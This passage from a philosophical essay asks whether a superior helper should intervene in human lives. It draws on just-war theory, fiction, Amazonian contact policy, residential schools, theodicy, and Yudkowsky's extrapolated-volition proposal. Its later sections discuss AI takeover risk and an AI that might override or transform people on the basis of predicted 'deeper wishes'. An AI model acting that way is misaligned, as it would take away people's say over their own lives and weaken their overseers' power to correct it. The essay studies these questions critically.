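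Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, answers critics who thought his book protected tyrants. He argues partly that foreigners know too little about a country's history, loyalties and resentments to judge how its people stand towards their government. They must therefore presume some "fit" between the two unless its absence is obvious. Foreign armies may have no right to invade even when a tyrant's subjects have every right to rebel. The argument about foreigners' ignorance would not apply to the helper, which by assumption understands the country better than its own citizens do.

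The rest of Walzer's answer still applies. He thinks living people have a right to work out their common life as members of a community with a past, and that outsiders can violate this right even when they mean well. If citizens are slow to rebel, perhaps because they are used to the government or think the odds are bad, an invader rushes them and substitutes its own idea of prudence for theirs. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom objected that an attack aimed only at a government that already denies people their rights can hardly deprive them of more. Walzer replies that people who are free to rebel are also free not to. This is a fair reply for people who have considered rebelling and decided against it, but it offers little to a political prisoner whose neighbours have decided to put up with the government.

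Walzer allows outsiders to help a nation that is fighting to secede from an empire, and to counter another foreign power's interference in a civil war. He also allows them to stop a government from massacring or enslaving its people and, in a 1980 addition, from expelling very large numbers of them. Speaking about *Arguing About War* (2004), he said the invasion of Iraq did not meet his standard because no massacre, ethnic cleansing or mass enslavement was in progress. *The politics of rescue* gives three interventions that did: India's in East Pakistan, Tanzania's in Uganda and Vietnam's in Cambodia. Singer's refugees came from East Pakistan, and most of them were able to go home after the Indian army won a two-week war there, a few weeks after he wrote his appeal.

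Walzer's argument for intervening to stop a massacre only partly applies to the 170,000 deaths that happen every day. Some of his reasoning covers both, since a people cannot determine its own future if it is dead. But he makes an exception for massacre partly because a government that slaughters its subjects no longer speaks for them, and nobody else can speak in time. A country with malaria usually still has a working society, which a visitor could ask whether it wants help. Walzer notes that it would be odd to accuse invaders of any crime if a clear majority welcomed them, and the same would surely be true of doctors.

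### The Prime Directive and the progressors

In *Star Trek*, the Prime Directive forbids the crews of Starfleet, which explores space for a federation of planets, from revealing themselves to less developed civilisations or interfering with their development. The writers repeatedly invented cases that make the rule look terrible. In "Homeward", a planet is about to lose its atmosphere and the captain refuses to save its inhabitants. Starfleet has already let sixty races die out in obedience to the rule. If the rule is meant to protect a civilisation's natural development, it makes no sense to apply it to one that is about to die out.

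Captain Picard gives a different defence in the episode "Symbiosis". He says history has proved again and again that interfering with a less developed civilisation is "invariably disastrous", however good the intentions. Evidence could support or refute this claim, unlike an appeal to natural development.

According to the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, we see no aliens because they are deliberately leaving us alone. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, include this among a wide range of possible scenarios, without assigning probabilities. They think an advanced civilisation could, at best, help to end hunger, poverty and disease, though its knowledge might be less useful for social problems. They also warn that even visitors who wished us no harm might infect or demoralise us. If benevolent aliens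 have been watching us, it would be reasonable to ask why they did not intervene during the Black Death.

The Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky wrote about people who find it hard not to intervene. Their "progressors" come from a happy future Earth and live undercover on backward planets to speed up progress there. In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), written before they coined the term, an Earthman posing as a nobleman called Rumata lives in a medieval kingdom that is murdering its scholars. He rescues one of them, Budakh, and asks him what he would advise a god to do for people.

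Budakh suggests that the god give everyone food and shelter. Rumata says that the strong would take them from the weak. Budakh then proposes providing so much of everything that nobody needs to steal, but Rumata thinks people who got everything for nothing would lose interest in life. Budakh suggests making people love work and knowledge above all else. Rumata doubts that this would differ from wiping out humanity and replacing it with another. Budakh says that in that case the god had better leave people to go their own way. Rumata answers that he cannot, because his heart is full of pity.

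The scholar proposes aid, transformation and leaving humanity alone. Rumata accepts none of them, and compares transformation to substitution. His objections to aid are weaker than they sound. A god could presumably stop the strong from robbing the weak, and a child doesn't lose interest in life just because he isn't hungry. Rumata has a better reason for refusing to leave humanity alone, since someone who feels pity and can help needs a strong reason to do nothing.

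In a later novel, *The Waves Extinguish the Wind*, the humans of Earth begin to suspect that an older civilisation is sending progressors to them. Toivo Glumov, who investigates, used to be a progressor himself. He says that he brought people nothing but good and that they hated him for it. He thinks they were within their rights, because the gods had come without asking permission, and in secret because they knew the answer would be no. He objects to the lack of permission, so his complaint applies even to a sincere and capable helper who makes no mistakes, unless that helper asks first.

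### People who have not been asked

Asking isolated peoples in the Amazon whether they want contact is itself dangerous, because the meeting can spread deadly disease. Several dozen Indigenous groups there avoid all outsiders, some because their ancestors fled killings and slave raids during the rubber boom. For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials tried to win such groups over with gifts. In 1973 the brothers Orlando and Cláudio Villas-Bôas, who had spent their careers defending Indigenous peoples, made contact with the Panará, whose land lay in the path of a new road. By 1975 only 79 of the several hundred Panará were left, and most of the others had died of disease.

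In 1987 Brazil changed its policy at the urging of Sydney Possuelo, a government explorer who had led contact expeditions. Officials now watch isolated groups from a distance and try to keep everyone else off their land. They make contact only if a group seeks it or faces a grave threat. This policy is itself a kind of intervention, close to the kind Mill approved of when he said that intervening to enforce non-intervention is "always rightful".

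Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from Contact-Related Epidemics among Indigenous Populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected accounts of 117 contact-related epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed over 11,000 people, almost a hundred per epidemic, among peoples who often numbered only a few hundred. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the deaths. Travellers and missionaries were more likely to record a bad epidemic than a mild one, so the average may be too high. The researchers also found that death rates fell steeply with time since peaceful contact and, separately, as the decades passed. This suggests that contact need not be as deadly now as it was in 1900.

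Walker and Hill argued in the journal *Science* the same year that loggers, miners and drug traffickers will reach the isolated groups whatever governments do, and that such small populations are unlikely to survive indefinitely on their own. They concluded that governments should make planned contact first, with interpreters and with medical staff who stay for more than a year. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, called the proposal dangerous. It said that these groups have made their wishes clear, that they do well where governments actually protect their land, and that earlier experts had also believed they could manage contact safely.

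An incident in 2014 partly supports each side. Members of an isolated group came out of the forest near the border with Peru, apparently after outsiders had attacked them, and caught influenza. A government medical team treated them, and there were no reported deaths. So prompt medical care can prevent a disaster, as Walker and Hill say, but these people had chosen when to make contact. The two sides disagree more about whether Brazil and its neighbours can keep intruders out than about the value of isolation.

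In an October 2025 report, Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries and warned that half of them could disappear within ten years. The estimate comes from a campaign group and is hard to check. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights announced its first judgment about peoples living in isolation, holding Ecuador responsible for failing to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane. That September, a Peruvian government commission voted against a large reserve for isolated groups that Indigenous organisations had sought for about twenty years.

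A superior intelligence would be in a better position than Brazil. It could avoid spreading disease and probably keep intruders out as well, so most of what Walker, Hill and their critics disagree about would not apply. But it would still have trouble asking people whether they wanted help. The isolated groups have refused contact with outsiders they have good reason to fear, but most of them have never had the chance to consider vaccines, and nobody can tell them about vaccines without making contact. Likewise, humans could refuse the superior intelligence's help only after learning that it existed, and by then they could no longer live as if they were alone. That loss seems bearable, and it is much smaller than what the Panará suffered. A helper that stayed silent to spare people this loss would be deciding for them that they would rather have malaria than know the helper exists.

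### Schools meant to improve people

Canada's residential schools tried to change people as well as their circumstances. From the 1880s the federal government paid churches to run boarding schools meant to turn Indigenous children into Christians with the habits and language of settlers. It made attendance compulsory in 1920, and the last schools closed in the 1990s. At least 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children attended them. Staff commonly punished children for speaking their own languages, and many children saw their parents only in the summer, if at all.

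Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up under a legal settlement with former pupils, gathered more than 6,000 statements and published its final report in 2015. It confirmed about 3,200 deaths. For roughly a third, neither the government nor the school had recorded the child's name, and for about half they had recorded no cause. A register that researchers are still adding to now lists more than 4,000 deaths. In the early 1940s, pupils died at nearly five times the rate of other Canadian school-age children. Former pupils filed almost 38,000 claims for physical and sexual abuse. The Commission called the policy cultural genocide, meaning the destruction of whatever allows a group to continue as a group. It also reported that some former pupils were grateful for their education or remembered individual teachers with affection.

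Ignorance explains little of this. In 1907 the government's medical officer, Peter Bryce, reported that nearly a quarter of the 1,537 pupils he had information about were dead, mostly from tuberculosis. Officials did not carry out the reforms he wanted, and thirteen years later they made the schools compulsory. The Commission concluded that the government had wanted to escape its treaty obligations and gain control of Indigenous land. Many of the missionaries and teachers had no such motive and sincerely thought they were saving children, but their good intentions did not make the schools much safer.

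### What a better helper could learn from this

The obvious reply is that the helper isn't like the societies that did this harm. McMahan observes in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* that most military interventions serve only the interests of the state that intervenes, and that even a state with a good cause will almost certainly exploit its advantage. The helper is assumed not to do this, and it wouldn't spread tuberculosis or leave children with abusers either. If greed and incompetence caused all the harm in these histories, we can learn nothing about the helper from them.

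To test this, suppose the schools had been excellent. The teachers are kind, and the children are healthy and grow up prosperous and contented, but they cannot talk to their grandparents and have no wish to. Most of the harms the Commission described are absent. The parents have still lost their children in a way they would have done almost anything to prevent, and their language and religion may die with them. That loss is real even though the schools did everything they set out to do, and a helper that is better at changing people is more likely to cause it.

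The imaginary schools also show that the kind of help matters. A doctor who visited the same villages and treated tuberculosis would have left the children with their parents. Picard's claim that interference always ends in disaster is false for help of this sort. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, and an international campaign wiped it out by 1977. The historian Paul Greenough has described vaccinators in South Asia breaking down doors and holding people down, which caused resentment and may have made later health work harder. Still, hardly anyone thinks those countries would have been better off without foreign help.

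Most of those who ran the schools, and a great many colonial officials, would have said that they were benevolent and knew best. So although the record is weak evidence about what a perfect helper would do, it is much stronger evidence about how far to trust someone who claims to be one. It gives a society reason to be very slow to hand over its children, even to a visitor whose medicine works.

### A God who does not intervene

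Theologians have dealt with a version of this problem for far longer than novelists. If God is perfectly good and can do anything, it is hard to see why he leaves people to suffer. The British philosopher John Hick gave an influential answer in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), which he traced back to the second-century bishop Irenaeus. In Hick's view, God made people immature, rather than perfect and later fallen, and put them in a world where they could grow into something better. Hick calls this growth soul-making, and he argues that goodness achieved through hard choices is worth more than goodness that is built in.

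Hick asks the reader to imagine a world without any pain. Bullets would turn soft before they hit anyone, and a climber who fell would float to the ground. Nobody could hurt anybody, so there would be no point in being careful or kind, and no such thing as courage. Hick also argues that God has to keep an "epistemic distance", so that his existence is not obvious. People living in plain sight of a being with unlimited power and goodness would hardly be free to turn towards it or away from it for their own reasons.

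Critics object mainly to the amount of suffering and to where it falls. Some danger may build character, but it is hard to believe that this required the Holocaust. Suffering also falls on those who cannot build character from it, such as babies who die at three months. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation*, estimate from hunter-gatherer and historical populations that about a quarter of children used to die in their first year and nearly half before adulthood. The American philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies, with nobody there to feel sorry for it.

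Hick replied to these objections that if suffering always went to those who deserved it or would profit from it, nobody would feel compassion for the victims or hurry to help them, so suffering has to look random. This explains why some suffering should be undeserved, but not why there should be so much of it. He also admitted that his theory fails unless there is a life after death in which everyone, including the baby, eventually completes the process.

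A helper could use very little of Hick's argument. It cannot promise the baby another life, so if it lets her die for the sake of soul-making, only other people can grow from her death. Hick also argues about a world with no pain at all, and the helper could cure malaria without creating one. People would still fail, lose friends and fall in love with the wrong person. Human medicine has already prevented much of the suffering that such a helper might address. Fewer than one child in twenty-five now dies before the age of five, and parents today do not seem noticeably less brave or kind than the parents who used to bury half their children.

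The idea of epistemic distance carries over better. It gives the helper a reason to be discreet, since people who could see a vastly superior being at work every day might stop acting for their own reasons, much as the scientists in *Childhood's End* stopped doing research. But a helper that did good entirely in secret would be doing what Glumov came to regret. Hick's God can perhaps avoid this objection because he made the people he is hiding from and they live in his world, whereas a visitor would be intervening in a world that was already theirs.

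## Can a helper follow what people would want if they knew more?

A helper that cannot ask people what they want without revealing itself could try to work out what they would say. With people it has already met, it might still try to work out what they would want if they knew more, because their answers may be based on mistakes. For example, a man who refuses a vaccine because he thinks it is poison does not want to die of measles. If the helper acts on what he would want once he knew the facts, it can at least claim to be serving his values and not its own.

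The American philosopher Peter Railton worked out a version of this idea in 1986. In his best-known example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill far from home and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who starts with Lonnie's character but has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account that is what is good for Lonnie. The account relies on what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, not what he wants for himself, so it can recommend that Lonnie see a doctor even though Lonnie-Plus has no use for one.

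Philosophers call this an ideal adviser theory, or a full-information account of a person's good. Loeb (1995) traces its appeal to two intuitions. The first is that nothing is good for a person unless it is connected with something that could motivate her. The second is that her motives are better when she is well informed than when she is ignorant. Defining her good by what she would want if she were fully informed fits both intuitions.

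In 2005 David Enoch asked why people who think that value depends on our attitudes should idealise those attitudes. We trust a good watch over a broken one because there is a correct time for it to show. But if nothing is good until somebody wants it, there is no independent fact about what is good for better-informed desires to match more accurately. In Lonnie's case, a quick answer is that he already wants to feel better and wants the milk partly as a means to that. It is harder to justify correcting a wish that doesn't depend on a factual mistake.

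### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to give a future superintelligent AI a task that did not depend on its programmers' moral opinions. While Railton was explaining what a person's good consists in, Yudkowsky wanted a procedure for finding out what to do, and he thought the first thing people would want from it might be a better procedure.

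Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B. A friend who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into A. She could also let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Moving the diamond gives Fred his prize but also a false belief about how good he is at guessing. So even a helper who is certain what Fred wants still has to decide how to treat him.

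Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and asks what code he would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. By then he might have become any of several people who would write different programs, and the Fred of today might not recognise those people. Yet he already has wishes that bear on the question. He has never seen a paperclip, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips. Similarly, people who could not follow a plan for redesigning the brain could still tell the helper that they do not want to stop loving their children.

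### The definition, clause by clause

Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", with some further conditions. The example of the boxes illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see after another week of thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough.

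If we were more the people we wished we were, our motives would change as well as our beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but an inspection of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

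This partly answers Enoch, because the standard that corrects Fred's wish is another of Fred's own wishes. But the example is convenient, because if Fred had seen his mercy as a weakness and hoped to outgrow it, the same step would have favoured the murder. Yudkowsky suspects that most people want to be kinder than they are, though he calls his grounds for this suspicion worthless.

"Had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another. Fred would argue, make friends and pick up ideas, as he does in life, rather than reflect alone.

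The remaining clauses deal with disagreement and with the procedure itself:

- **Converges rather than diverges.** Where the future depends on choices that people have not yet made, the AI keeps their options open and waits.
- **Coheres rather than interferes.** Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled preference held by 60%.
- **Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.** People have a say in which of their desires count, so Fred could leave out his hatred.
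- **Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.** The procedure can rewrite or replace itself. If people on reflection would not want a machine to act on their extrapolated wishes, it shuts down.

The last two clauses look circular, since the machine needs some method of extrapolation before it can find out which method people would prefer. Yudkowsky accepts that somebody must choose a starting point and that different choices may lead to different final procedures. He hopes that any decent starting point will work. This is a serious weakness if the helper is a visitor from another species, because its own values could influence the starting point without anyone noticing, including the visitor.

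Somebody must also decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky includes everyone now alive and would let them decide whether to add chimpanzees later. He gives the programmers no extra votes. He also refuses to write in a list of rights, because if he chose ten he would get at least three wrong. Without such a list, an extrapolated majority could do terrible things. He admits that if only a fifth of people turned out to care about fairness, the rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds.

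### Spread, muddle and distance

Two of Yudkowsky's three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation are spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nothing the AI can find out will make the prediction more certain. Muddle is inconsistency, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't.

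Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to him, though it wouldn't necessarily make him angry.

Yudkowsky would let people depart only slightly from each other's stated wishes when acting on what they believe the other person would want with more knowledge. He thinks people are bad at judging this and too fond of meddling, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky would not trust a politician who claimed to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks a powerful machine needs different precautions. A genie that warned Fred his wish would kill him, and then granted it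 because Fred told it to stop arguing, would not have helped him.

The helper is in the genie's position, and by assumption it has neither of the human faults that Yudkowsky mentions. But if it overruled people's protests by claiming to serve their deeper wishes, it would sound like the politician.

### Why distant selves may veto but not command

Yudkowsky gives a very distant extrapolation of people's wishes some weight, but more as a reason to prevent actions than to take them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. He thinks this would probably justify preventing anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he does not think it would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now.

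The rule weakens positive instructions faster than warnings as spread, muddle and distance increase. An action also needs more agreement the more possible futures it rules out. Preventing a nuclear war rules out a few and leaves people free to choose among the rest. Making everyone into a contented philosopher rules out almost all of them, so it would need far more agreement. When the wishes are too chaotic to read, the AI leaves the problem pending, asks its programmers, or shuts down rather than guessing.

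A helper that followed this rule would deflect asteroids without much hesitation. Nearly everyone wants to survive and would agree at once if someone explained the danger, and afterwards they could live as they liked. The rule distinguishes results that people clearly want to avoid from results that somebody predicts they will one day admire. It does not distinguish acting from doing nothing, so the helper could also eliminate malaria, even though that might take an enormous effort. Most aid would pass easily, but transforming people, for example by redesigning human curiosity, would have to meet a much higher standard because it relies on a prediction that they will come to admire the result.

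Ageing is a harder case. Suppose the helper finds that many people want a cure, but that their distant successors would probably regard it as a dreadful mistake, for reasons the helper cannot make anyone understand. Under the rule, the helper should listen carefully to that warning. But a dying woman denied the cure would lose her life because of an objection nobody could explain to her. The cheesecake example is persuasive partly because so little is lost by sparing a cheesecake. When people die because a veto is obeyed, it seems wrong to give an incomprehensible objection much more weight than an incomprehensible endorsement.

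Yudkowsky had second thoughts within two days of writing the rule. He worried that if every large change needed so much agreement, people might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt forever. He kept the rule in the starting procedure only where it would not have this effect, and otherwise moved it to his sketch of what a pleasant future might be like. That sketch also proposes that a machine set a few background rules for the world instead of managing people's lives.

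### Can one judge know what every life is like?

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view from which a person could see all her possible lives and know what living each one would be like. Rosati doubts that anyone could have such a view, as does David Sobel, who published a similar criticism in 1994.

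A girl of eighteen might enter an enclosed convent or become a touring singer. Her adviser can't judge between the two from descriptions, because they leave out most of what matters about prayer or applause. The adviser would therefore have to live both lives. But if the adviser sang first, she would enter the convent remembering the applause, so she wouldn't experience the life of a nun who entered at eighteen and never knew anything else. If she entered the convent first, she would have the same problem with the singer's life.

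Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia. She lives one life, forgets it, lives the other, and gets all the memories back at the end. She then has experienced each life without memories of the other, but she must still judge them both with some set of tastes. If she has the singer's tastes, she may remember the convent as thirty years of boredom. Rosati argues that judging what a life is worth takes a personality, and any personality will suit some lives better than others. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations removed by idealisation "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone who has already tried everything, for example, can no longer be excited by the thought of trying something new.

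Sobel also worries that a perfected adviser might see ordinary human life as we see severe brain damage, and prefer death to returning to it. It would be a bad mistake for the helper to kill people on such advice. Railton's distinction partly answers this worry, because the adviser's job is to say what would be good for the ordinary person, not how much she would hate to become that person. But this only helps if the adviser can still appreciate an ordinary life as the person living it does, and Sobel doubts that she can.

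Some defenders of extrapolation no longer rely on a single judge. They would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different ages and growing in different directions, and let them vote and bargain. The nun and the singer would still disagree about the convent. There may be no fact about which life is better for the girl, and if so, a good theory should not imply that there is one. Yudkowsky would call their disagreement "spread" and leave the choice open. The girl could listen to both and decide for herself, which seems right in any case because it is her life.

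The two of them would agree about much else. Neither would want the girl to die of malaria at nineteen, go blind, or live through a famine. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are much stronger against a helper that wants to choose the best life for each person than against one that wants to know which disasters to prevent, since preventing disasters doesn't require ranking every life she might lead.

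### A stranger's wishes

Rosati's other objection concerns authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Enough information might break the connection. If a devout farmer were told that after five hundred years of study he would think his religion foolish and his grandchildren uninteresting, he might reasonably ask what this had to do with him. His later self may have learned something important or may just have worn out, and the farmer would find it hard to tell which. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the underlying idea that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person who lives it.

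Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account against Rosati's objection that it identifies a person with her present motives and so leaves no room for the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals can be among her motives. Yudkowsky similarly includes Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody in the extrapolation. This ties the extrapolation to the person at the beginning, but ideals change too, so the tie may not last for five hundred years.

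A bolder reply is that something can be good for a person even if she is incapable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines Rosati's five arguments against this view and finds that none of them succeeds. If he is right, the farmer's indifference doesn't show that the advice is bad. But the case for consulting idealised wishes at all would also be weaker, because a very intelligent helper might do better to study what is good for people directly and ignore what anybody would want.

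A change can also seem strange without being a mistake. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He is certain that any good future would contain something that horrifies people now. If people in the past could have blocked every change that shocked them, they would have preserved some of the worst customs in history.

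Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance, who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the process. The judge could not edit the outcome to suit their own taste. Yudkowsky was not sure whether such a person would be necessary. He could imagine handing the world to a volition that people found incomprehensible, but only if there were a comprehensible reason for doing so. This suggests that people should at least be able to understand the argument for trusting a helper, even when its plan is beyond them.

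### Soares, Christiano and the fledgling aliens

In 2023 two AI researchers, Nate Soares of MIRI and Paul Christiano, argued online about whether a powerful AI would care about humans even slightly. Christiano pointed out that humans care a little about creatures with no power over them. People enjoy looking at cows, for example, but also care a little about whether the cows get what they want. He guessed that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of any weak creatures that existed. Even a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough to give humans a decent life. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

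Soares replied that there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of weak agents, and that most would turn out badly for them. An AI might grant everyone's wishes and leave only the most careful wishers alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up, and babies have no opinion about that. He thought people's extrapolated volition was subtle to work out, and that most people do not yet realise they might prefer having an AI follow it to having their wishes granted more haphazardly.

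He also doubted that humans have the simple kind of care that Christiano described. Soares guessed that if humans met fledgling aliens, they would influence the aliens' development by teaching them the meaning of friendship, rather than fulfil their desires or leave them alone to mature. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same money could satisfy them in a way that also eventually led the fish to friendship. Most people would call leading the fish to friendship kind, but it would move them towards human values.

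Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary kindness. He argued that if we are trying to help some creatures and they really dislike the help, we should try something else. Some utilitarians might go ahead with a plan that the creatures considered as bad as murder, but most people would ask the creatures, learn that they objected, and stop. He thought it was misleading to suggest that responding this way requires a rare and exact form of caring.

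Soares answered that he was mainly picturing aliens with inconsistent preferences who approved each step and ended up somewhere they would not have chosen at the start, rather than aliens who hated the help. He said that people who receive power before wisdom can easily ruin themselves, as a teenager might if he could commit himself permanently to a foolish philosophy. He doubted that humans could give aliens power and wisdom in the right way without extrapolating the aliens' volition, and he expected that humans would be tempted to tilt the extrapolation towards friendship if they tried.

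Christiano said that this changed the subject. He was asking whether a kind species would do something to a weaker species that the weaker species considered as bad as death. He imagined the aliens talking before the humans arrive. One hopes the humans will let them get on with their lives, and another is sure the humans will impose a transformation as bad as murder. He said real attempts to respect others' preferences usually involve autonomy, self-determination and what the others want locally, none of which requires a theory of extrapolated volition.

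Another commenter asked whether the worst case was just leaving the aliens alone, since a human who was afraid of ruining them could decline to give them power or wisdom. The commenter added that anyone who really cares about an alien's preferences can also care about how the alien would want to reflect on those preferences. On this view, doing right by someone means doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me".

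Leaving the aliens alone is a safe fallback if they are getting on well, but a very bad outcome if their children are dying, even if the visitors didn't cause it. The fallback also works better for power and wisdom than for medicine, because medicine is less dangerous and the aliens can say whether they like the result. Christiano's rule of trying something else if the aliens dislike the help covers most aid. Soares seems to be right that the rule is less useful for transformation, because an alien who has learned friendship may be delighted with it, and no one is left to dislike the help.

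Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with random goals might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them. Oliver Habryka, who joined in, doubted that kindness to existing creatures would survive long reflection. He expected that after enough thought he would see no reason to favour the minds alive in 2022 over better minds that could exist. Christiano replied that this was a claim about human nature, and he did not believe that people given time to think would get rid of 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. If Habryka is right, extrapolating the helper's own values could be as dangerous for humans as any mistake about human values.

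Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss the dangers of superhuman AI in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. One of its online supplements, MIRI's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, lists ways in which a machine might care about "free people getting what they want" and still make them miserable. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might satisfy cruelty and revenge along with love, or govern forever by the values of the 2020s. It might let people change while steadily pushing them towards its own odd tastes, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

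The supplement also compares such an AI to human conservationists, who want to preserve nature but would remove some parasites if they could. An AI might likewise want to preserve humanity but change parts of it. MIRI offers these as examples, not predictions, and most of them concern a machine that came to care about people by accident. A sincere helper would have no odd preferences to impose. But it would still have to decide whether revenge counts as something people want and whether the values of the 2020s should be final, and sincere benevolence does not settle either question.

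The supplement keeps the 2004 idea. It says that getting an AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser looks achievable in principle one day, and easier than listing every human value, though far beyond present methods. It says that, in practice, it matters more that an AI would let humans correct it when they notice a mistake.

### Niceness

Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on "otherness and control", comes closer to Christiano's idea of kindness. He thinks being nice partly means responding directly to others' preferences. If aliens do not want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, whether or not we think the world is better with them in it. He would like humans to be creatures that aliens would not be afraid to create. That means treating others with respect, not enslaving them, and helping them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice.

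Carlsmith thinks that more than preferences matters, partly because a theory that counted only preferences would have to give weight to the wishes of sadists. He relies instead on something like liberal tolerance. In his example, a group of law-abiding, friendly people fill their garages and gardens with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a sad waste, but they should not break in to put the space to better use. Similarly, he thinks that if someone woke up among peaceful aliens who felt no pain and spent everything they had on paperclips, that person should mostly leave them alone. He would allow intervention against torture or genocide, because the interference would protect somebody from a worse violation.

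A helper with this attitude would treat what people actually want as having some authority, even if it predicted that a wiser version of them would want something else. It might find human television as dull as paperclips and still let people keep it, though it could tell them what it predicted. This attitude fits badly with long extrapolations of what people would want but well with short ones, since the man who thinks the vaccine is poison only has to learn that it isn't.

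Carlsmith also questions Yudkowsky's view of whose wishes should count. He thinks that if humans already shared their world with other intelligent beings that had moral standing, such as some future AIs, those beings should plausibly have a say too. Excluding them because they are not human would be prejudice, and excluding them because their values differ would justify excluding many humans as well. The same reasoning might give a visiting helper a vote on the Earth's future, at least once it had settled here, which would be uncomfortable if there were a great many visitors.

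Unlike humans, his peaceful paperclip-makers cannot be hurt, and that difference is important. People get ill, bury their children and ask for help, often from gods they believe are listening. In praying, they are not inviting aliens to intervene, and they are certainly not consenting to a new kind of mind. But a helper that gave weight to what people already want would not need to extrapolate very far to learn that they want their children to live.

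## When is a change in values growth, and when is it replacement?

Some help, such as curing a sick child, gives people something they already want, but other kinds would also change what they want afterwards. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human starship meets aliens called the Super Happy People, who have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble among themselves. They feel the suffering of others as their own, so they propose to rid humanity of all three. In return, they would acquire a sense of humour, make art that humans like and learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures.

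On the same voyage the humans have met the Babyeaters, who eat most of their own conscious children and think this is right. The Super Happy People plan to alter them too, by force if necessary, so that they eat only infants who are not yet conscious. The human crew had been considering something similar, a treatment to stop Babyeater children from growing up wanting to eat babies, and had not thought of offering the Babyeaters anything in exchange. So the crew cannot consistently object to every forced change of values.

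Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the ship's leader, Akon, accepts the offer. Many people kill themselves before the aliens arrive. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain one last time, boards the aliens' ship and lives happily ever after. In the other, his crew blow up a star to cut the aliens off from Earth, although most of the fifteen billion people living around it cannot escape in time.

The altered humans would presumably be grateful. Gratitude is good evidence that help was worth having when the person might not have felt it had the help been bad. A patient thanks her surgeon if her knee works and complains if it doesn't, so her thanks are evidence that it works. But suppose the aliens' procedure leaves 99 people in 100 grateful whether it is good or bad for them. Their gratitude then wouldn't change the odds that it was good for them, though their happiness would still be real and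 would count in favour of the change.

### Thanks after the fact

In his 1972 article on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin described parents who restrict a child as wagering that the child will later see they were right. He called this "future-oriented consent". Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) based a general account of when paternalism is justified on actual consent, whether given before or after the act. An obvious objection is that anyone who could rewrite minds could do anything to anybody and then make them consent to it.

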